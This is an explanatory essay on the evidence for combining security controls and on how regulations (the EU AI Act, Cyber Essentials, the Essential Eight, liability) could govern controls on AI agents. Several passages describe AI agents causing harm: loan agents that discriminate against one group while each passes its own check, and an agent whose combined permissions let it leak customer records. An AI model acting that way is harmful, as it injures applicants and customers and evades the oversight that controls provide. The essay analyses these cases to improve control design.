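Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and Romero (2023) studied business accounts at Microsoft that had shown suspicious activity. They estimate that multi-factor authentication reduces the risk of account takeover by 99.22 percent, and by 98.56 percent even if the password has leaked. All three work at Microsoft, which sells multi-factor authentication, but Woods and Seymour cite a study of Google accounts that also found large effects.

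The effect looks much smaller for whole organisations. Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.44 means a 31 percent lower chance of a claim, the smallest effect among the eleven controls it tested.

These results can be reconciled because stealing a login is only one route into a company. Multi-factor authentication can't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in an unpatched server. Suppose that 31 percent of all claims begin with a stolen login and that multi-factor authentication prevents 99 percent of those. Total claims then fall by about 31 percent, which is the drop that Marsh McLennan's ratio implies. The control could therefore stop nearly every attack that uses a stolen login and still leave most of the company's risk in place.

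Woods and Seymour suggest that companies also lose some of the benefit by introducing the control inconsistently. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of takeover in a year. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one is about 63 percent. If the control is 99 percent effective, protecting every account reduces this to 1 percent. If the company protects only 900 accounts and attackers choose their targets at random, the chance is about 10 percent. But if attackers direct all their attempts at the 100 unprotected accounts, each of those faces ten times the risk, and the chance that at least one is taken over is still about 63 percent.

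Marsh McLennan's data seem to fit this pessimistic case. The company asked separately about three uses of multi-factor authentication:

| Where the organisation requires it | Ratio of claim rates |
|---|---|
| Remote logins | 1.25 |
| Administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

A ratio below 1 means that organisations with the control had more claims than those without it. Marsh McLennan concludes that multi-factor authentication has a strong effect only when a company uses it everywhere, which would be a small-scale example of partial adoption achieving little.

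The figures are too weak to support this. The ratio for administrator accounts covers everyone who answered yes to that question, including organisations that protected everything, so it doesn't describe organisations that protected only those accounts. The ratio also makes protecting administrators look harmful, though it seems very unlikely to cause breaches. Larger companies with more to steal may be more likely to have the control, or companies may have added it after an attack. Chance could also play a part, and Marsh McLennan gives no margins of error to help judge this. Whatever explains this result could just as easily explain the apparent gap between partial and full use.

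The two datasets may also involve different attackers. In the Google study, a check using the owner's device prevented 94 percent of attacks that began with phishing but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour point out that Marsh may work with large organisations whose attackers have the skill and money to get around a login check.

### Six easy controls

If co-adoption distorts the figures for single controls, researchers can study sets of controls instead. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) used a compulsory government survey that asked Israeli companies about 20 controls in 2020 and 2021. The researchers picked out six that are relatively easy to adopt: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

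After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, companies with all six controls were about 10 percentage points more likely to have had an incident in the past year. Gandal and colleagues don't conclude that the controls cause attacks. Attackers prefer certain companies, which then have more reason to protect themselves, and many companies buy protection after an attack. In a later working paper, Gandal and Moore (2026) found direct signs that attacks lead to adoption, as attacked companies went on to adopt a broader range of controls than companies that had not been attacked. These patterns make controls look less useful than they are, whereas co-adoption usually makes them look more useful. Both biases could affect Marsh McLennan's ratios, and it is unclear which has the larger effect.

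To get around the problem, Gandal and colleagues used government security guidance from June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Among the 993 companies that knew about the guidance, they compared the 384 that said they had fully implemented it with the rest. They treated implementation as a sign of vigilance, and assumed that vigilance affects incidents only by leading companies to adopt more of the controls in the survey.

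On this basis, they estimate that having all six controls reduces the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent for large companies with high revenue that sell online and use cloud services. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent margin that runs from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. The estimate also can't apply to every company, because the same calculation would give a small company with none of these risk factors a chance below zero. An "incident" includes any attack that security staff had to handle, even if it failed, and only about 10 percent of the companies with incidents reported harm.

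The 42 percent is for companies with all six controls, and the 80 percent is for companies that lacked at least one of them. Companies in the second group still had 13 of the 20 controls on average, compared with 18 in the first, so the study doesn't compare having controls with having none.

Gandal and colleagues estimate the effect of completing a set of controls and the effect of having more controls, whichever they are. Both estimates rest on the same difference between companies, so a large benefit from completing the set is weaker evidence for complements. Their regression results imply that companies implementing the guidance were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have an incident, after adjustment. These companies were also 15.4 points more likely to have all six easy controls and had 1.24 more of the 20 controls on average.

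If completing the set of six explains the whole difference, doing so lowers the risk by 5.8 divided by 0.154, or 38 points. If instead every control helps a little regardless of the others, each additional one lowers the risk by 5.8 divided by 1.24, or 4.7 points. Going from 13 to 18 controls would then reduce the risk for the same large companies from 81 to 58 percent. The study can't distinguish these explanations because there is only one difference to explain. Gandal and colleagues say that they draw no conclusions about particular controls.

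Woods and Seymour's main finding also casts doubt on the assumption about vigilance. If how well a company runs its controls matters so much, vigilant companies probably run theirs better as well as having more of them. Some of the 5.8 points would then come from better use of controls that both groups had.

### Forty-five breaches reconstructed

Researchers can also examine individual breaches, rather than compare companies, to see which controls would have stopped them. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) did this for 45 real incidents, using reports from a company that manages security for others. They drew each incident as a tree of events leading to the damage and marked the points where a control could have blocked the next step.

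They began with the five controls in Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme: firewalls, secure settings, user access control, malware protection and prompt software updates. They then considered five more: staff training, logging and monitoring, security policies, encryption and backups.

In their judgement, the Cyber Essentials controls alone could have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks at the earliest steps. Another 19 called for a combination of Cyber Essentials and additional controls, and additional controls alone could have stopped the last one. The results vary greatly by type of attack, as a count of their individual cases shows:

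| Type of incident | Incidents | Cyber Essentials alone | Combination | Additional controls alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Ransomware | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Running other malware | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Phishing | 15 | 1 | 13 | 1 |

The five basic controls, a partial set, would have been nearly enough against attacks on software flaws. They would almost never have been enough by themselves against phishing, which depends on deceiving an employee, so most of those cases also called for staff training. How much a company would benefit from this partial set therefore depends mainly on how its attackers usually get in.

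Some of the 19 combined cases may involve substitutes rather than complements. Badva and colleagues distinguish sequential controls, where each depends on the one before it, from parallel controls, where any one can stop the attack if the others fail. Sequential controls resemble detection and response, which are complements, while parallel controls resemble several barriers on one route, which are usually substitutes. The researchers give examples of both but don't report how many of the 19 cases are of each kind.

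The counts also depend on how much of each attack is considered. When Badva and colleagues looked at the whole first phase of each incident rather than only its earliest steps, Cyber Essentials alone was enough in 17 incidents, and the other 28 required a combination.

These are all judgements about what would have happened, and they assume the missing controls would have worked. Woods and Seymour make a similar objection to an earlier analysis of Cyber Essentials, which found that the controls would at least partly mitigate 98.5 percent of the flaws affecting four imaginary companies. That analysis assumed prompt patching and chose flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them. Badva and colleagues avoid the problem of random selection by using real attacks, but their sample includes only successful ones, so it can't show how often the basic controls stopped attacks at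 companies that had them.

### Access controls in IBM's breach reports

IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches is the source of the best-known figures on AI controls. IBM (2025) reported that 13 percent of the organisations it studied had a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97 percent lacked proper AI access controls, which is the figure Choi cites. According to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the next edition found that roughly one in five organisations had such a breach and that 92 percent of those lacked the controls. The fall from 97 to 92 percent doesn't show that companies improved, because IBM's sample changes every year.

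Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the new edition, puts the share with an AI-related breach at 21 percent. It explains that access controls here include multi-factor authentication and role-based access, which gives people only the permissions their jobs require. These controls are fairly close to permission scopes, though they also limit who can use the AI at all.

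The 92 percent figure is evidence for the controls only if a smaller share of organisations without an AI breach lacked them. IBM's 2026 study allows a partial comparison, since 40 percent of all the organisations in it used access controls on AI models and data. If the survey question behind this figure measured the same thing as the one about proper access controls, AI breaches occurred at about 4 percent of the organisations with controls and 32 percent of those without. That eightfold difference would be larger than any of Marsh McLennan's ratios.

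There are good reasons to doubt this difference. An organisation might have some access controls but not proper ones, and it is more likely to decide that its controls were not proper if it has just had an AI breach. IBM also examines factors one at a time, and organisations with AI access controls probably have other controls too, so co-adoption could inflate the difference, as it can inflate Marsh McLennan's. Emerging Europe also notes that IBM's sample is not statistically representative.

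A more basic problem is that IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach, which leaves out every organisation whose controls kept attackers out altogether. The sample is still useful for learning how attackers got in. For AI breaches, the most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins and the interfaces that connect them, at 27 percent, and badly configured cloud systems, also at 27 percent.

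Suppose that 1,000 companies have strict access controls and 1,000 do not. Among those without, 20 have an AI breach in a year and 80 have some other breach. Among those with the controls, both numbers are halved, to 10 and 40. A researcher who studied only the 150 breached companies would find that AI breaches made up 20 percent of breaches in both groups, and might conclude that the controls did nothing. The researcher would also have to count the 1,850 companies without a breach to see that the controls had halved the breach rate.

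## Rules that require individual controls

A law that requires one control also changes what companies do about the others. If the software company has to keep logs, it might hire someone to read them, or it might cut its spending on sandboxes to pay for the logs. Governments have reason to consider such laws because outsiders suffer part of the harm from weak security. When an agent leaks a customer database, the customers bear some of the loss, so the company may choose less protection than they want.

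### How companies respond to a mandate

If companies can freely choose their other controls, Topkis's theorem implies that requiring one control makes its complements at least as attractive as before. A company that used neither of two complementary controls may then adopt both, even though the law requires only one.

Companies can also respond in less helpful ways. In these invented examples, each control costs 20 and the law requires control A.

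| Situation | A alone saves | B alone saves | Both save | Controls before the law | Controls after | Loss saved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, free choice | 10 | 10 | 60 | Neither | Both | 0 and 60 |
| Complements, compliance on paper | 10 | 10 | 60 | Neither | A in name only | 0 and 0 |
| Complements, budget for one control | 10 | 40 | 70 | B | A | 40 and 10 |
| Substitutes, free choice | 35 | 50 | 53 | B | A | 50 and 35 |

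The good result in the first row depends on the price of B. If B cost more than the 50 it adds to the savings, the company would adopt only A, which costs 20 and saves only 10.

A company might technically comply by keeping logs that nobody can search. Such logs achieve nothing, and they could do harm if staff believe they are useful and check the agent less carefully, as the students did when they double-checked a robot.

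In the last row, the law lowers the company's protection even though the company doesn't cheat or run out of money. Without the law, its best choice was B alone. Once it has to have A, B adds only 18 for a cost of 20, so the company drops B and keeps A, the weaker control. The regulator could have avoided this by requiring B instead, but only if it knew which control worked better at this company.

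### The theory of second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described the general problem in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They showed that if one of the conditions for an ideal economy can't be met, it is generally no longer best to meet all the others, and meeting more of them can make things worse. A polluting monopoly is a standard example. Monopolies usually produce too little, so breaking one up normally helps, but breaking up a polluting one would also increase pollution.

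The same reasoning applies to controls that a company can run at different levels. Let v(a, b) be the net gain from running control A at level a and control B at level b, and let a* and b* be the ideal levels. If the company can't raise A to a*, the best level of B is the one at which

∂v(a, b)/∂b = 0

for the actual value of a. This is still b* if the level of A doesn't affect how much more B is worth, which means that the controls don't interact. With diminishing returns, the best level of B is below b* if the controls are complements and above b* if they are substitutes. A regulator who copied the practices of the best-run companies would therefore ask too much of some other companies and too little of others.

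Detection and response show how large the error can be. Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million a year and the two controls together save $1 million × d × r, where d is the share of harmful events it detects and r is the share of those it stops. Detection costs $400,000 × d² and response costs $400,000 × r². The company then does best by running both at 100 percent. But another company can't hire enough security staff, so it stops only 20 percent of the events it detects.

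| Detection | Response | Loss saved | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 100% | 20% | $200,000 | $416,000 | −$216,000 |
| 25% | 20% | $50,000 | $41,000 | $9,000 |

The understaffed company does best with 25 percent detection. A law requiring 100 percent would prevent another $150,000 of losses but cost the company $375,000. That money would have done more good if the company could have spent it on response.

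### US hospitals under security rules

US hospitals are a useful test case because they face laws on protecting patient data and must disclose large breaches. *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) distinguishes investments that organisations made before a security failure from those they made in response to one. The data covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's Vanderbilt University post, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Proactive investments were associated with fewer failures, but the association was weaker under outside regulatory pressure.

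In an appendix, Kwon and Johnson measure the investments in money. Each additional unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate 4.0 percent lower where no law applied, but only 0.9 percent lower where one did. The size of this gap is uncertain, since the estimate is only about 1.9 times its standard error.

The same estimates suggest that the law helped. For an organisation with no security investment, it was associated with a 79 percent lower failure rate. The weaker effect of investment therefore doesn't mean that regulation made hospitals less secure. Legal pressure and proactive investment look like substitutes, because each was associated with a smaller reduction in failures when the other was present.

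Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones. Temple University's seminar summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, explains that an organisation under a mandate may concentrate on meeting it instead of analysing its own threats. But the hospitals that invest voluntarily may also have the most to gain. If a law makes hospitals with less to gain invest too, the average benefit falls even if every hospital complies in earnest.

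Another study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance with rules significantly improved actual security at hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect at those with mature ones. Mature hospitals may already have been doing most of what the rules required. The study measured compliance by the hospitals' own view of it, which may be too favourable.

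According to Kroll (2014), Johnson concludes from this study that regulators should encourage hospitals to develop and maintain their own security plans instead of giving them checklists. Hospitals that regularly updated such plans got much more from their security investments. Kroll helped collect the data and sells security reviews, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The advice also suits mature hospitals better than immature ones, which may not know enough to write a good plan.

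A third study comes closer to testing whether combinations matter. *Security practices and regulatory compliance in the healthcare industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) grouped 250 healthcare organisations by their security practices. The group with the highest compliance balanced technical measures with others such as training. But the organisations were again rating their own compliance, and those with both kinds of practice will naturally comply better with rules that cover both. The comparison doesn't show that these organisations had fewer breaches.

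### Certification and compliance on paper

A certification scheme for hospitals produced different results for different threats. The US government offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records if they attested that they made "meaningful use" of the records and protected the data. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of these standards with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group.

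| Type of breach | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidents by staff | More | Fewer |
| Deliberate, by staff | No link | No link |

Staff accidents rose in the first year, perhaps because new systems disrupt people's routines. Anyone who looked only at those accidents would have concluded that the scheme was harmful. Regulators who introduce a control for AI agents might see a similar rise in mistakes before the benefits appear.

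*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), the largest hospital study, followed more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. It tried to distinguish substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it mainly wants to look compliant. Among hospitals classified as symbolic adopters, more security technologies were associated with a rising likelihood of breaches. The rise was much smaller among substantive adopters and was not statistically significant. By 2013, the estimated yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters.

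This result is weaker than it sounds, because nobody observed how the hospitals used their technologies. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over time, so one group was bound to look worse on breaches. Angst and colleagues interpreted that group, which had the steeper rise, as symbolic adopters, partly because its hospitals tended to be smaller, older and run for profit, as their theory predicted. The data also include only reported breaches, and a hospital with more security technology may discover more breaches to report.

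If this interpretation is right, a mandate is most likely to fail at small organisations, which have the least money to implement it properly. The study of 243 hospitals suggests that mandates help most at organisations with immature security. A small hospital could also have immature security, so a mandate's effect there may depend on whether the hospital gets help with implementation and whether anyone checks the result. Angst and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospitals facing active inspections were more likely to adopt quality programmes in practice and not only in name.

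### The case against mandating specific controls

Woods and Seymour argue in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that laws requiring specific controls are "unlikely to result in risk reduction", because how a company runs a control seems to matter more than whether the company has it.

A law could, for example, require companies to fix every known software flaw within a set number of days, but attackers never use about 95 percent of them. Restricting the law to severe flaws would still waste effort, because the usual measure of severity was a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use. The US government instead paid for better information, including a public catalogue of flaws and a list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

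Such information can help a lot. Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched flaws and its staff can fix 100 this month. Attackers will use 50 of the flaws. If the staff choose at random, they will fix about five of those 50. With a perfect list of the flaws attackers will use, they can fix all 50. The information and the staff's work are complements, since a list of flaws doesn't help a company that never installs patches.

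Woods and Seymour suggest a similar public list of risky settings. For AI agents, it could include unrestricted internet access during tests and powerful credentials in files the agent can read, both of which contributed to incidents in 2026. A small company could check its agents against such a list without working out the dangers for itself.

But few of the studies they reviewed were designed to measure cause and effect, so the evidence about what mandates do is only indirect. A company also can't run a control well if it doesn't have it. The five basic Cyber Essentials controls alone might have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks that Badva and colleagues reconstructed, and compliance improved security at the immature hospitals. A required minimum could therefore stop many common attacks even if it does nothing for companies that already exceed it.

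A law can also specify how companies must run a control. A rule that says "use a sandbox" would allow one with open network access, so the law could instead say "block network access except to approved sites". But detailed rules can go out of date. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, a review, criticises the US agency that runs Medicare for requiring only simple antivirus and antimalware tools from hospitals. Banking regulators often avoid this problem by regulating a company's procedures instead of its technology. Rules about procedures are easier to check and go out of date more slowly, but companies can easily document procedures without following them.

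### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for several controls, but it also requires companies to consider how those controls interact. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stop it if necessary. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A coding agent that fixes an export button would not normally be high-risk, so most of these duties would not apply to the software company.

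Article 9 requires developers to manage a system's risks throughout its life. When choosing their measures, developers must give "due consideration" to how the Act's requirements affect one another, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

This wording covers interactions between controls, but "due consideration" is a weak requirement that a developer might meet by discussing interactions in a document without measuring any. Other parts of the article are stricter and require developers to test their systems to find the most appropriate measures, using metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying these requirements, and it could use the guidelines to ask for tests of controls in combination.

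According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for" automatic logs. A system could meet this requirement even if nobody read its logs, although the Act separately requires companies that use high-risk systems to monitor those systems. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page lists more specific information that logs must include, such as who verified the results. This makes the log and the human check more useful together, because an investigator can find out who approved each result.

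The Act sets no such minimum contents for the logs of other high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs, which record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are insufficient where people and AI work together because they can miss failures in how people delegated work or exercised oversight. A log might record that a reviewer approved a loan decision but not whether she had opened the file.

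These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

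For each kind of system, the EU postponed the requirements together, so developers will have to start providing logs and human oversight at the same time. If the two are complements, this is better than introducing them one at a time, because the first might achieve little on its own.

### Passing every check separately

A company can meet every requirement and still not achieve what the requirements are for. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), by De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the bank Santander, shows this for AI agents that decide on loans. In its example, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the agents lower one group's scores because its shorter credit histories make them less certain about it. Each agent still meets its requirement, which is to treat applicants with the same adjusted score in the same way.

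Suppose both groups' original scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700. The agents subtract 10 points from the scores of applicants with long credit histories and 40 from the scores of those with short ones, then approve anyone who still has at least 600. They approve 45 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Every agent passes its own check, but the bank could still break a rule that limits the difference in approval rates between groups.

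De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe a similar problem with permissions, which can each be acceptable alone but together allow an unauthorised chain of actions. For example, the software company's agent may need to read customer records for one task and send emails for another, but an agent that can do both can leak the records. A rule requiring approval of each permission would not catch this unless the reviewer considered the combination. The researchers support their argument with a proof and simulations but have not tested their proposed remedies in a working bank.

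### Rules that require several controls

Australia's Essential Eight, eight security measures from the country's cybersecurity agency, goes further than the AI Act in treating controls as a system. It covers updates to applications, updates to operating systems, multi-factor authentication, limits on administrator rights, control over which programs can run, restrictions on Microsoft Office macros, safer application settings and backups. Each measure has several maturity levels, and organisations are meant to reach the same level on all eight before moving up on any.

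Whether this is good advice depends on the routes to harm. Suppose a company can afford either eight controls that each stop 40 percent of attacks or four that each stop 80 percent.

| Routes and threats | Eight controls at 40% stop | Four controls at 80% stop |
|---|---|---|
| One control per route, random faults | 40% | 40% |
| One control per route, adaptive attacker | 40% | 0% |
| All controls on one route, independent failures | 98.3% | 99.8% |

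The first two rows assume eight equally good routes. Equal maturity is far better than the uneven plan against an attacker who can look for an unguarded route. It makes no difference against random faults, and it leaves about ten times as much risk as the uneven plan when all the controls guard the same route. The Essential Eight doesn't match any row exactly. For example, application control and macro restrictions may stop the same malicious file, while backups help after an attack has succeeded.

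The British scheme Cyber Essentials instead certifies a company only if it meets the requirements for all five controls in a fixed bundle. Some government contracts require the certificate. A company therefore can't meet a mandate for one of these controls by dropping another, though it could still cut something outside the bundle, such as logging or backups. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the company's own answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests, which makes it harder to comply only on paper, but it costs more.

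In the United States, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments from six large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If the standards only list controls, an auditor may do little more than confirm that each one exists. An auditor could also switch controls off one at a time and in pairs in a test environment, which would give regulators some of the evidence on combinations they now lack. Large AI developers can afford such tests much more easily than small software companies.

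### Four ways to write a rule

A government that wants companies to control their agents can require one control, require a bundle of controls, set a standard for the outcome, or make companies pay for the harm their agents cause, with or without insurance. Each approach works under different conditions.

| Design | Works best when | Cost for small companies |
|---|---|---|
| One required control | It saves a lot alone, or companies respond by adding its complements | Low, but wasted if the control does little alone |
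| Required bundle | The same controls are complements at most companies | Higher, and partly wasted if the controls are substitutes |
| Outcome standard | Someone can measure how well a company's controls work together | Testing may cost more than the controls |
| Liability or insurance | Companies or insurers understand the interactions, and someone can pay for the harm | No required controls, but a large claim or high premiums could be ruinous |

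A rule that requires one control can leave a small company worse off than a rule that requires two, if the controls work much better together. Suppose each control costs $20,000 a year whatever the company's size, and one control reduces the expected annual loss by 10 percent while two reduce it by 60 percent. A company with an expected annual loss of $100,000 would then lose $10,000 a year by adopting one control but gain $20,000 a year by adopting both.

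If each control instead halves the remaining risk, small companies may be better off with only one. A company with an expected loss of $50,000 gains $5,000 by adopting one control but loses $2,500 by adopting both. Before requiring fewer controls to protect small companies from excessive costs, a regulator therefore has to know whether the controls it leaves out are complements of the ones it keeps.

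The EU tries to limit the burden in other ways. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new regulation extends several forms of relief, including simpler documentation and lower limits on fines, from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees. This reduces the cost of proving compliance and the penalty for failure, but a small company still has to pay for the controls themselves.

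### Standards for outcomes

An outcome standard lets each company choose its own controls, so the regulator doesn't need to know which are complements. The EU recently adopted a rule close to this. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The EU lists possible safeguards, such as filters and training models to refuse requests, but doesn't require a particular set. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

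Measuring the outcome is harder for an agent that rarely causes serious harm. A company with a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious incident will have one every 50 years on average, so three years without one is weak evidence that it is safe. Regulators therefore have to rely on tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attack in 100 succeeds, a company needs about 300 independent attacks that all fail, or about 3,000 to show that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds. The attacks also have to adapt to the company's controls, which takes skilled testers.

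Small companies could share this cost. The provider of a coding agent could test a standard configuration once, and thousands of companies could use it. The results would apply only to customers that kept the tested settings and faced similar threats. A company that gave the agent an extra credential would open a route that the tests had not covered.

### Liability and insurance

Liability also leaves the choice of controls to the company. If it has to pay for all the harm its agent causes, it has a reason to choose the combination that saves it the most for what it spends. But a small company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $200,000 in assets has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing $5 million of harm to others. The expected harm is $100,000, but the company's own expected loss is only $4,000. A $20,000 control that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50,000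 but save the company only $2,000, so the company would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer covers the full harm and charges less to companies with good controls. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they can learn which combinations work more easily than any single company can. But they have to find out what each customer actually does, because relying on a questionnaire would turn insurance into another checklist.

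Courts also need a way to decide whether a company was careless. Woods and Seymour cite research showing that US states don't define "reasonable" security consistently. They see liability as more promising for companies that sell insecure software, if a judge or regulator sets clear rules. For agents, such liability could shift some responsibility from the small company to the developer, which chooses the default settings and knows more about how they interact.

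### A separate case for requiring logs

Requiring logs may be justified even if logging alone saves the company little. A court needs records to determine whether an agent's action came from a user's request, an attacker's instruction or the agent's own mistake. An insurer needs them to learn which controls failed. Logging therefore complements liability and insurance, and much of its benefit goes to people outside the company, who don't pay for it.

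This argument supports requiring companies to keep usable records and report serious incidents, but not merely requiring them to install logging software. Rules that make companies disclose their failures can also improve later rules. Woods and Seymour note that breach notification laws created the data on breached companies that many academic studies use.
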